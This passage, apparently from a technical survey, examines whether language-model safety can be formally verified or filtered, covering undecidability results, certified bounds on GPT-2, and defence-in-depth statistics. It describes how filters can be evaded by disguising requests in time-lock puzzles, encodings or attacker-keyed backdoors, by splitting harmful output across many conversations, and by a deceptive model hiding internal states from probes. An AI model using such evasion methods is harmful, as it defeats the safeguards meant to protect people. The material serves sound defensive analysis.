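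If that machine counts as high as its memory allows, the shortest text the transformer accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. That is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ symbols for n = 6 and more than 10¹⁵⁴ for n = 9. No attacker could send a prompt that long, but a verifier that has to cover inputs of every length cannot stop after checking the short ones.

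The difficulty depends on how attention breaks ties. In the hard cases, each position attends to the most recent of the equally good earlier matches, which lets the transformer compare neighbouring entries of a counter. If each position always attends to the earliest match instead, the problem is in NEXPTIME. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other kinds of transformer that cannot encode large counters and might therefore be easier to verify.

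| Transformer | Length of input | Deciding whether it accepts anything |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised encoder, exact numbers | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Idealised encoder, bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Idealised encoder | Limit given as strokes | NP-complete |
| Idealised encoder | Limit given in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-width encoder, arbitrary position signals | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
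| Unique hard attention | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

### Rice's theorem and AI systems

Some writers draw a more sweeping conclusion from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it.

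*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the halting problem to a gatekeeper who reads an AI agent's code and must decide whether it will ever take a forbidden action. For any program M, one can write an agent that runs M in isolation and takes the forbidden action if M stops. This agent is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a gatekeeper who always decided correctly would solve the halting problem.

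Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to general AI. If a general system can carry out any computation, and safety is a property of behaviour that some systems have and others lack, then no verifier can decide correctly for every such system whether it is safe.

The assumption about computing power has some support. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that transformers that generate text can simulate any computer program if they can write unlimited intermediate steps. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends the theory to softmax attention. Deployed models, however, have limited memory and stop after a limited number of tokens.

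The requirement that one verifier handle every system is harder to justify. A developer wants to know about one model, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question. Such a question is always formally decidable, because either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The developer still has to find out which program is right, and a proof about that one model would be enough.

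Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that checking arbitrary models is undecidable, but argue that developers need not start from arbitrary models. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, which can yield an unlimited number of systems, and requiring every system to halt after a finite number of steps.

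This reply also depends on a guarantee that combining safe operations gives a safe system. Reading a private file and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file. The proofs must therefore cover how operations combine, and someone must first define which results count as harmful.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a finite system that always halts can be checked only while it stays fixed, and even then the check may be far too slow. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no single method certifies all finite systems. A system that rewrites itself could become any of them, and no program can always predict whether the system's next version will still be safe.

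But a developer could let the system adopt a new version only if a proof of safety comes with it, and would then not need to predict every possible rewrite. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. This rule would block some safe improvements because nobody could prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita mentions this kind of method and considers it a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. The sacrifice is real, but every version that runs could still have a certificate.

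Pérez-Acle finds that a gatekeeper can still expose any unsafe program's violation by running it for long enough, but that no system of checkable evidence can clear every safe program. For example, an agent might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and take the forbidden action if it finds one. This agent is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is true.

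With a time limit of T steps, every program becomes checkable, but any checker that is always right must spend nearly T steps on some programs. A gatekeeper can avoid these long checks by refusing programs it cannot clear. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty came from deliberately constructed programs and was not typical of random ones. A trained network is neither random nor built to defeat a verifier, so it is unclear how often training produces hard cases.

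### Finite prompts

Every deployed language model has a maximum prompt length, so whether it is safe on all prompts is decidable in principle, but testing every prompt is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of exactly ten tokens, and testing just those at a billion billion per second would take about 3 × 10²⁴ years.

A proof must therefore use the model's structure to rule out many prompts at once. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, examine when this is possible for a model that should never reveal a secret, given a judge that recognises leaks and a limit on prompt length. Deciding whether some prompt causes a leak is NP-complete, and a leaking prompt is short evidence that anyone can check by running the model. Certifying that no prompt causes a leak is co-NP-complete, with short evidence for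 "no" instead of "yes".

This also limits how short certificates can be. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any proof system whose proofs can be checked quickly will lack short certificates for some safe models, so even an unlimited search would not find them.

Random answers can make the problem even harder. Suppose the certificate must guarantee that every prompt has at most a 1% chance of causing a leak. Deciding exactly whether a single prompt meets this limit may require adding up the probabilities of a vast number of possible answers. Sampling answers is enough if the true probability is clearly above or below 1%, but the result applies only to that prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also works with one fixed prompt. It computes a lower bound on the probability of harmful outputs, so it can show that the prompt is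 dangerous but not that it is safe.

Some restricted transformers are easy to certify. Feng and Stiller consider a single attention head that forms a weighted average of values vᵢ, one for each token, with positive weights bᵢ. Suppose each value and weight depends only on the token and its position, and the model leaks when

β + (Σ bᵢvᵢ)/(Σ bᵢ) > 0

for some constant β. Multiplying by Σ bᵢ turns this condition into

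Σ bᵢ(vᵢ + β) > 0.

Each position now contributes its own term, so the worst prompt has, at every position, the token with the largest value of bᵢ(vᵢ + β). For ten positions and 100,000 tokens, a program has to compute a million terms instead of running the model on 10⁵⁰ prompts. If the largest possible sum is not above zero, this calculation is a complete proof.

The method still works if earlier layers combine each token with a few of its neighbours. It fails when attention can reach the whole text in two successive layers, because the second layer then operates on values that already depend on every earlier token. Feng and Stiller proved that certification is co-NP-complete for such models, even with one head per layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for experiments, has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

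*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) finds a similar boundary within a single attention head. The head scores each token by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query computed from the current position and a key computed from the token being scored. If the query is fixed, a program can efficiently compute the worst case over ranges of token embeddings. If the query can also vary over a range, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. For a given list of permitted token substitutions, a program can efficiently compute the exact worst case, even when the query changes.

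When the set of prompts is small, it is possible to check them all. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and ran each model on every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 cases where this full check found a leak, a test of 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak 41% of the time on average. The full check's result also depended on how the software ran the model, as processing the prompts in batches instead of one by one changed the verdict in one of 48 cases.

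A proof can have the same weakness if it describes a slightly different program from the one in use. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that verifiers often treat a network's numbers as exact, whereas the running program rounds them. They also note that the standard format for verification queries allows each query to refer to only one network. A developer who wants to use a second network as the judge would first have to merge the two.

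### Models built to be verifiable

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses these hardness results to argue against general guarantees of alignment, but accepts that they concern the worst case and that particular systems may be easy to verify. For example, a chatbot that answers 1,000 approved questions and refuses everything else can be verified with 1,000 checks, however complicated its network is.

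Sälzer and colleagues likewise note that their undecidability theorem applies only to methods that are both sound and complete. A developer can instead use a sound but incomplete verifier and train the network to suit it, as Gowal and colleagues did with interval bounds. Another option is to design the network to be certifiable, like the image networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, try something similar for text. They use C-RASP, a small programming language based mainly on counting that can express much of what transformers compute. To recognise correctly nested brackets, for example, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets and accepts the text if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the final counts are equal.

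Their software learns such programs from examples and translates them into a language used for embedded systems that has good automatic checkers. It can prove, for instance, that two programs accept exactly the same texts, of any length. This is undecidable for C-RASP in general, but learning and verification together took at most 300 seconds on each of the team's benchmarks. The benchmarks are simple formal languages like the one with brackets, and nobody has written a useful chatbot in C-RASP.

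### The largest transformers verified so far

Most verification tools target networks other than transformers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Transformers are a newer subject, and Bollig writes in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that researchers have so far addressed their verification "only sparingly". Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as largely out of reach of verification.

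Memory is a practical obstacle even for simpler networks, because a verifier has to store large tables of bounds in addition to the weights. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tested two ways of splitting this work between two graphics processors. One halved the peak memory, but its bounds became hundreds of units too loose on a deeper network. The other gave the same bounds as a single processor and saved 34–39% of the peak memory on wide networks. Their experiments did not include transformers.

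Ataei computed certificates separately for each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of CROWN, a widely used method that propagates linear bounds through a network. Each bound limits how far one head's output can move, and that output is only one contribution to the model's answer.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further and analysed GPT-2 small from its token embeddings to its output. With 124 million weights, it is, to their knowledge, the largest language model for which anyone has reported such a result. They tried to certify that the most likely next token stays the same when every number in the embeddings changes by up to 0.002. In 45 of 50 cases, their method certified that this token stays ahead of the rest of the top 20. Against the full vocabulary of about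 50,000 tokens, it certified 20 of the 50.

These results are not strict proofs. The method approximates the network by a simpler function and needs a bound on the approximation error. For results that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues estimated this error from samples and, for GPT-2, doubled the estimate to be safe. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but an unusually large error between the samples could still make a certificate false. They also give a fully proved error bound, which is much looser.

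For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the team certified only which token receives the most attention in an early layer. The method succeeded in 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per input. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may also be stable.

The permitted changes are also very small. By the team's calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the way to the nearest other token. The perturbation set therefore contains no text except the original, so the certificate does not cover replacing even one word. It also applies only to the next token, not to whether a complete answer is harmful.

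## Whether a filter can recognise every disguised request

Nobody can yet verify a large language model on all prompts. One alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. The filter must recognise every harmful request that the model would answer, however it is disguised. Composed transformations make this hard because the filter has to undo every step to read the request. If the model can undo a whole chain and the filter cannot, the filter has only meaningless text to judge.

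Filters usually use much less computation than the models they protect, because developers run them on every prompt and want to limit delay and cost. The gap is widest in the number of sequential steps. A filter that reads the prompt once passes it through perhaps 50 layers, while a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs through all its layers 10,000 times, and each run can build on the last.

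*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can recognise every disguised request, however it is trained. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 2, accepted 34% of the prompts in their original form and between 66% and 88% when they were put into simple encodings. These figures count every accepted prompt, whether or not a model could decode it. A better filter could undo such encodings, so the proof needs a disguise that provably takes time to remove.

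### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. The creator multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, publishes the product n and a starting number r, and encrypts the message with the key

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not help.

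The creator knows p and q, and so can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator instead divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. With primes of several hundred digits and a billion squarings, the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications.

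Nobody has proved that solvers need the factors of n to take a shortcut, but decades of experience in cryptography suggest that they do. A large quantum computer could find those factors. Newer puzzles are based on problems that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with every kind of puzzle.

### The theorem on prompt filters

The theorem starts from a program, G, that writes harmless prompts like those of ordinary users. The filter has to accept nearly all of them, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. G's prompts must also be varied enough, because the proof hides a puzzle in G's random choices.

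The next premise is that the filter is much faster than the model. If the model can take about t steps in a row, the filter takes far fewer than t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The last premise is that time-lock puzzles of the 1996 kind are secure. The conclusion is:

For every such source G and every model M, there exist a model M′ and a source of harmful prompts G′ such that no filter this fast can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G.

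M′ responds to a prompt from G′ as M would respond to the harmful request hidden in it. It responds to nearly all prompts from G exactly as M does, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the difference. The filter can reject prompts from G′ only slightly more often than prompts from G, and this gap shrinks as the primes grow. A filter that accepts 99% of innocent prompts therefore catches little more than 1% of the harmful ones.

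The proof relies on a program like G using random numbers to pick each word. G′ writes prompts in the same way, but it replaces the random numbers with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. These numbers look random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle, so the prompt reads like any other from G. Without sharing a secret with the attacker, M′ recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

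### The limits of the formal statement

The theorem requires a larger speed gap than "much faster" may suggest. The proof does not fix ε, but if ε were one half and the model could take 10¹² steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million. It does not cover a filter that always takes a hundredth of the model's steps, because t/100 exceeds t^ε when t is large.

The assumption that prompts vary enough is also demanding. A secure n has about 2,048 bits, and r is about as long. If each word of a prompt were chosen freely from 32 equally likely words, it would carry five bits, and n and r alone would take more than 800 words. A strict limit on prompt length would therefore prevent this construction.

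The hidden request, by contrast, is very short. Its length in bits grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter, the number that sets the size of the primes. It can therefore encode little more than the position of an entry in a list of harmful requests.

M′ depends on G but not on the filter, so a single model defeats every fast filter. But Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that the theorem does not establish that the original model M can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the result to every filter-based system and all future technology. That is more than the theorem supports, since a model that refuses everything, for example, needs no filter.

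### Models that share a key with the attacker

If the model and the attacker share a secret key, ordinary encryption can replace the puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time filter can then recognise the harmful prompts, even if it is far more powerful than the model. They assume only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Such a model has a backdoor, which Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes as a piece of code that gives extra abilities to anyone with the secret key.

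In another variant, anyone can encrypt a request with the model's public key, but only the model can decrypt it, using its private key. The filter also has the public key, but this does not help it recognise what the request says. This variant requires secure public-key encryption, a stronger assumption than one-way functions.

More computing power does not help in either case, because the filter lacks a key inside the model. Both variants need a model that somebody has built or altered to help attackers, and Ball and colleagues accept that such settings may be uncommon.

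### Filters that rewrite prompts

A filter may also reword a prompt before passing it on. This would usually destroy the hidden puzzle, because M′ recovers the random numbers from the prompt's exact words.

Ball and colleagues therefore replace the puzzle with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a text's word choices that a program with the right key can detect. Suppose some watermark is undetectable without the key and survives every edit in a class E. Then, for some model and some source of prompts, a filter limited to edits in E must either reject the prompts or let them trigger a harmful output, and it cannot reject them without also rejecting innocent prompts.

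The formal statement of this theorem assumes that the attacker and the model share a secret key, but the informal statement omits this premise. The proof also gives a weaker result than the main theorem, because the watermark only switches the model into a harmful mode and does not carry a particular request. Which filters the theorem covers depends on E. No known watermark survives all edits, so the theorem does not cover a filter that rewrites each prompt from a summary unless a watermark can survive that rewriting.

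### Filters on outputs

In the main theorem, M′ gives its harmful answer in plain language. A good output filter could recognise and block that answer, so the theorem does not show that a system that also has such a filter would fail.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters. For every model M, prompt x and measure of harm H, there exist a model M′ and a measure H′ such that the outputs of M′ are harmful under H′, H′ agrees with H on nearly all of M's answers to x, and no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

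The proof constructs both the model, M′, and the measure of harm, H′. M′ writes harmless-looking text with a puzzle hidden in its word choices, and H′ counts the text as harmful because of what solving the puzzle reveals. Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They have subtler cases in mind, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. Readable instructions for a weapon are easier to recognise as harmful.

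The formal version uses puzzles that take exponentially many steps to solve, so no real user could extract the harmful content either. With an easier puzzle, a user could extract it, but the theorem would then cover only filters that run for much less time than the user needs. A filter given that much time could solve the puzzle too.

### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. They base part of their argument on applying Rice's theorem to the programs that people ask language models to write, but they accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs and memory are limited.

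They also prove a theorem about outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, that a forbidden text is still forbidden in any code the user can decode, and that the filter does not know which codes those are. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit every output or none. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some reversible transformation turns the first into the second, so the permitted text might be the forbidden one in code. Requiring a stable label over an open attack language led to the same dilemma.

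These assumptions are too strict. Under them, a filter must reject the output "yes" because it might stand for a recipe, but a user who had set up that code would already need to have the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues note that real attackers usually cannot predict the permitted outputs and would have to rely on general methods such as encryption. Encrypted text normally looks random, so a filter could reject it, unless the model hides it in ordinary prose as M′ does. The theorem also does not cover filters that read the output together with the prompt, which may contain the encoding instructions.

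### Forbidden answers in permitted parts

Even a filter that judged every output correctly could fail to prevent harm, because a user can combine harmless outputs into something harmful. For example, malicious software may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses, and a user can request each function in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. The user doesn't need to disguise them, because no single conversation contains anything the filter should block.

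This problem affects certificates as well as filters. A proof that a model gives a harmless output for every prompt does not establish that several outputs together are harmless. To establish that, a certificate would have to cover everything a user receives, possibly through several accounts and from several models.

The attacker must know which parts to request and how they fit together. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but the letters are useless to someone who does not know their order. Glukhov and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a filter permits only two outputs. A model that follows the user's instructions could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, which a provider could easily notice. This case also assumes that no input filter blocks the instructions.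 Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

### Contrived models and real ones

An obvious objection to the main theorem is that nobody would train a model to search its prompts for hidden puzzles, as M′ does. Ball and colleagues admit that M′ is contrived, but they point out that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed to matter only in theory.

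They also argue that an outside body may have to filter models whose internals it cannot inspect. Its filter would have to work for every possible model, so a single counterexample is enough to show that it fails. This argument is good when applied to a regulator that does not trust the developer, but it has less force for a developer filtering its own model, trained in good faith.

In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in unaltered models. They obtained harmful answers from four commercial chat products by disguising requests in ways that the models could decode but the filters did not. This shows that the gap between filters and models exists in practice, but they say that their method has no formal connection to the theorem.

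Unlike time-lock puzzles, the encodings that Fairoze and colleagues used can be undone almost instantly by a short program, so the filters lacked the right procedure more than they lacked time. Fairoze and colleagues reply that an attacker can always switch to another encoding, so a filter needs to be able to work out what a text contains in general. When they used DeepSeek-R1 as a filter, it detected all their attacks but took about 70 times as long as a fast classifier. A filter with enough time can evidently detect these attacks, but this doesn't prove that it would detect others.

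### Stronger filters and internal states

The main theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald give two reasons to doubt that this would solve the problem. Such a filter could replace the untrusted model, and someone would have to make sure the filter was safe. Neither reason is decisive. A filter only has to accept or reject, which may be easier to train and test than answering, and a developer might pay twice as much per answer for much better protection. But an equally powerful filter can still have adversarial examples.

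Ball and colleagues (2026) prove that, for some models, a much weaker filter fails. They do not show how much computing power a filter would need for a particular model, so their theorems do not establish their conclusion that resources for safety must match or exceed resources for capability.

A filter that reads the model's internal states could avoid the speed gap with little extra computation. M′ has to decrypt the hidden request before it can answer, so at some point its internal states contain the undisguised request. A small classifier that reads those states, known as a probe, doesn't have to decrypt the request itself. The main theorem does not apply to probes, because it assumes that the filter receives only the prompt. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters need access to the model's internals.

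Glukhov and colleagues also leave such filters out of their results, but doubt that anyone could guarantee the filters' reliability. A probe is a trained classifier, so an attacker can search for prompts that the model processes correctly but the probe misclassifies. A model built to deceive could also store the decrypted request in a form the probe does not detect.

### Rejecting what the filter cannot read

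A filter can also reject any prompt it cannot understand. This works against many ciphers without the filter having to decode anything. But it would not stop the prompts in the main theorem, which read like ordinary ones.

A filter that blocks all encoded text would also block people who have good reasons to send it. Fairoze and colleagues mention programmers who debug encodings, students of cryptography and people who write one language in the script of another. They add that an attacker can present a decoding task as a word puzzle or a translation exercise, so a filter that blocked all such tasks would have to reject much more than obvious ciphers.

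Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a version of a 2020 method by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which a classifier can abstain. The classifier applies every rule of a chosen kind that fits the training examples to each new input. If all the rules give the same answer, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it abstains. As long as the true rule is among them, every answer it returns is correct, even if an attacker chose the input.

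The notes also claim that this classifier rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, because any two rules that fit enough examples agree on nearly all such inputs. That does not follow, since each input may have a different pair of rules that disagree about it. Suppose the possible rules are "every prompt is harmless" and, for each prompt, "only this prompt is harmful". Any two of these rules disagree about at most two prompts. But if all the training examples are harmless, then for each new prompt, one rule that fits the examples labels it harmful and another labels it harmless, so the classifier abstains on every new prompt. The method needs further assumptions about the rules or the inputs to be useful.

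The strictest option is to accept only requests that match approved templates, such as one for scheduling a meeting with given people at a given time. As with the chatbot limited to 1,000 approved questions, a developer can check every case. Glukhov and colleagues add that if the set of inputs is fixed and the model's answers are not random, a table of stored answers can replace the model. Disguised requests don't work against such a table, but it is far less useful than a language model.

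## Defence in depth and measured failure rates

Developers of general-purpose language models usually practise defence in depth, surrounding the model with several safeguards, each meant to stop what the others miss. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the research organisation GovAI, lists five current practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting access to it, and evaluating it before release. Nobody has proved that any of these works on every prompt. Developers can only measure how often each safeguard fails and hope that several small failure rates combine into a very small one.

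### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers send a safeguard n attacks, drawn independently from one distribution, and it stops them all. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 attacks without a miss, the bound is 0.1%. A bound of one in a million would require three million attacks without a miss.

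*Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, which is slightly higher than the one-sided limit of about 3/n because it reserves half of the 5% error for a lower limit. Both are special cases of the Clopper–Pearson method of 1934, which also handles tests with misses. One miss in n attacks raises the one-sided limit to about 4.7/n, and five misses raise it to about 10.5/n.

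The testers have to fix n in advance. Someone who keeps testing until the bound looks good will sometimes stop when the results are good by chance, and needs a more cautious calculation called a confidence sequence. Picking the best of several safeguards causes a similar problem. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) deals with filters made of a language model and a written instruction. It computes an upper bound on the share of attacks missed under each of N candidate instructions, and divides the permitted error among them. With 20 candidates and a permitted error of 5%, an instruction that misses nothing gets a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

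A test that finds no failures cannot distinguish a rare failure from an impossible one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* points out that the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the failure rate is zero whenever no sampled output is harmful.

### Repeated attempts

A low miss rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a defence misses 0.1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance.

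Current models have higher rates than this. Gray Swan, a company that runs safety tests and red-teaming contests, publishes the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put it at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% on requests about biological weapons. At those rates, the probability that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 76% for chemical weapons and 95% for biological weapons. In a contest that month, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

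Real attempts are not independent, and attackers are not equally good. Gray Swan reports contest totals of 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, with 157,308 breaches. That is about 1,260 attempts per person and a success rate of 2.8%. If everyone had made that many attempts with the same chance of success, almost everyone would have succeeded, but only 1,179 people did. Many of the others probably gave up early. Still, the average rate is likely too high for a typical participant and too low for the best ones.

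A long conversation also gives an attacker repeated chances. If a certificate guarantees a safe answer in each turn with probability at least p, whatever came before, it guarantees a safe conversation of k turns with probability only pᵏ. For p = 0.99 and fifty turns, that is about 60%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by sorting the states of a conversation into groups, then separately bounding the chance of staying safely within a group and the chance of moving safely to another. It reports a guarantee about twice as high as pᵏ. The six models in its experiments were safe more often than the bounds guaranteed, as expected of a valid lower bound.

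### Certificates over distributions of prompts

Some statistical certificates replace the fixed list of test prompts with a program that generates prompts at random. The program may follow a grammar in which every rule has a probability, or a graph whose nodes hold pieces of text. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for the graph version. In one example, adapted from earlier work, each node is a harmful question, and lines connect questions with related meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, and a judge decides whether any of the model's answers is harmful. The Clopper–Pearson method turns the results of many such conversations into a confidence interval for the probability of harm.

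They applied the language to models that answer questions about pictures, using scenes from a driving simulator. Qwen2-VL, a small model, had to say whether a right turn was possible, which it was in every scene. From 200 scenes in clear weather, the team certified with 95% confidence that the model answers correctly 78% to 88% of the time. In heavy rain, the interval was 3% to 10%. The paper calls this a critical safety failure, although the model's errors were all to advise against turns that were possible. A result for Llava, another small model, is more worrying. When asked in clear weather whether the car needed to stop, it was right only 19% to 30% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

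Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether a model would reveal private data. They put random mixtures of jailbreak instructions in front of ten prompts based on company emails, producing 50 prompts from each. For each resulting prompt, they used a tool called Beaver to calculate bounds on the probability, across all possible outputs, that the model would keep an email address private. They concluded that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing the address. This figure is the average of ten certificates, each with 95% confidence, so the average does not strictly carry the same confidence.

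The result also depends on how the software picks the model's words. When the team sampled one answer per prompt with the default settings, they certified that Qwen-3 kept the data private 94% to 99% of the time. Default settings favour likely outputs, whereas Beaver also counts unlikely ones. Someone using the default settings would therefore see far fewer leaks than the 24% figure would imply.

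Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed models, because exact verification does not scale to them and outsiders cannot inspect the weights of commercial models. They may well be right, but an attacker does not draw prompts at random. An attack language can also serve as the distribution from which test prompts are drawn, once someone assigns probabilities to its programs. Like the bound from FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations, the resulting bound does not cover a deliberate search. If exactly one of 3.2 million chains always works, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, yet an attacker who finds it will succeed every time.

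### Three layers that each miss 5%

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 5% of attacks, and any layer can block an attack by itself. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

which is 0.0125%, or one attack in 8,000. Independence here means that an attack that has beaten some of the layers is no more likely than any other to beat the rest.

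Unless the three layers fail independently, their miss rates give only an upper limit on the system's miss rate. An attack has to get past every layer, so the system misses no more than the best layer does. If each layer misses 5% of attacks, the system could miss anywhere from zero to 5%. It misses the full 5% if all three layers miss the same attacks, in which case two of the layers are useless.

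If even a small share of attacks are hard for every layer to catch, multiplying the layers' miss rates can greatly underestimate the system's miss rate. Suppose 4% of attacks are hard, and each layer misses 80% of these but only 1.9% of the others. Each layer then misses about 5% of attacks overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, about 2% of all attacks get past the system, more than 160 times the product above. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past all three layers 51% of the time.

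Testers can avoid the question of independence by attacking the complete system and counting joint failures. By the 3/n rule, showing that the joint miss rate is at most 0.0125% takes 24,000 attacks without a breach, compared with a few hundred to estimate each layer's 5%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an error in any one component counts as a failure of the whole. In all 12 configurations it examined, sampling the compound failure directly gave a tighter bound than combining separately measured rates. The direct bound still applies only to the distribution of attacks in the test, however many layers the system has.

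### Why composed attacks make failures coincide

Layers can look independent in a test on simple attacks and then fail together against composed ones, as in the earlier example of three transformations that each defeat a different safeguard. An attacker who can see which prompts get through also keeps only those that pass every layer, so the layers fail together on all the remaining attacks, even if such attacks are very rare in the test distribution.

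Layers may also share a weakness from the start. Developers often train several classifiers on the same examples, so they tend to misread the same unusual texts. If the input and output filters are both weaker than the model, a disguise that only the model can decode can defeat both. The theorems on filters rely on this difference in capability.

Defence layers that use different information should share fewer failures. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They compared a probe that reads the model's internal states with two classifiers, one larger than the other, that read the conversation's text. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's also stopped more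 attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. However, the probe's scores were still correlated with the larger classifier's, and the attackers who produced these exchanges had not adapted to the new combination.

### Constitutional classifiers

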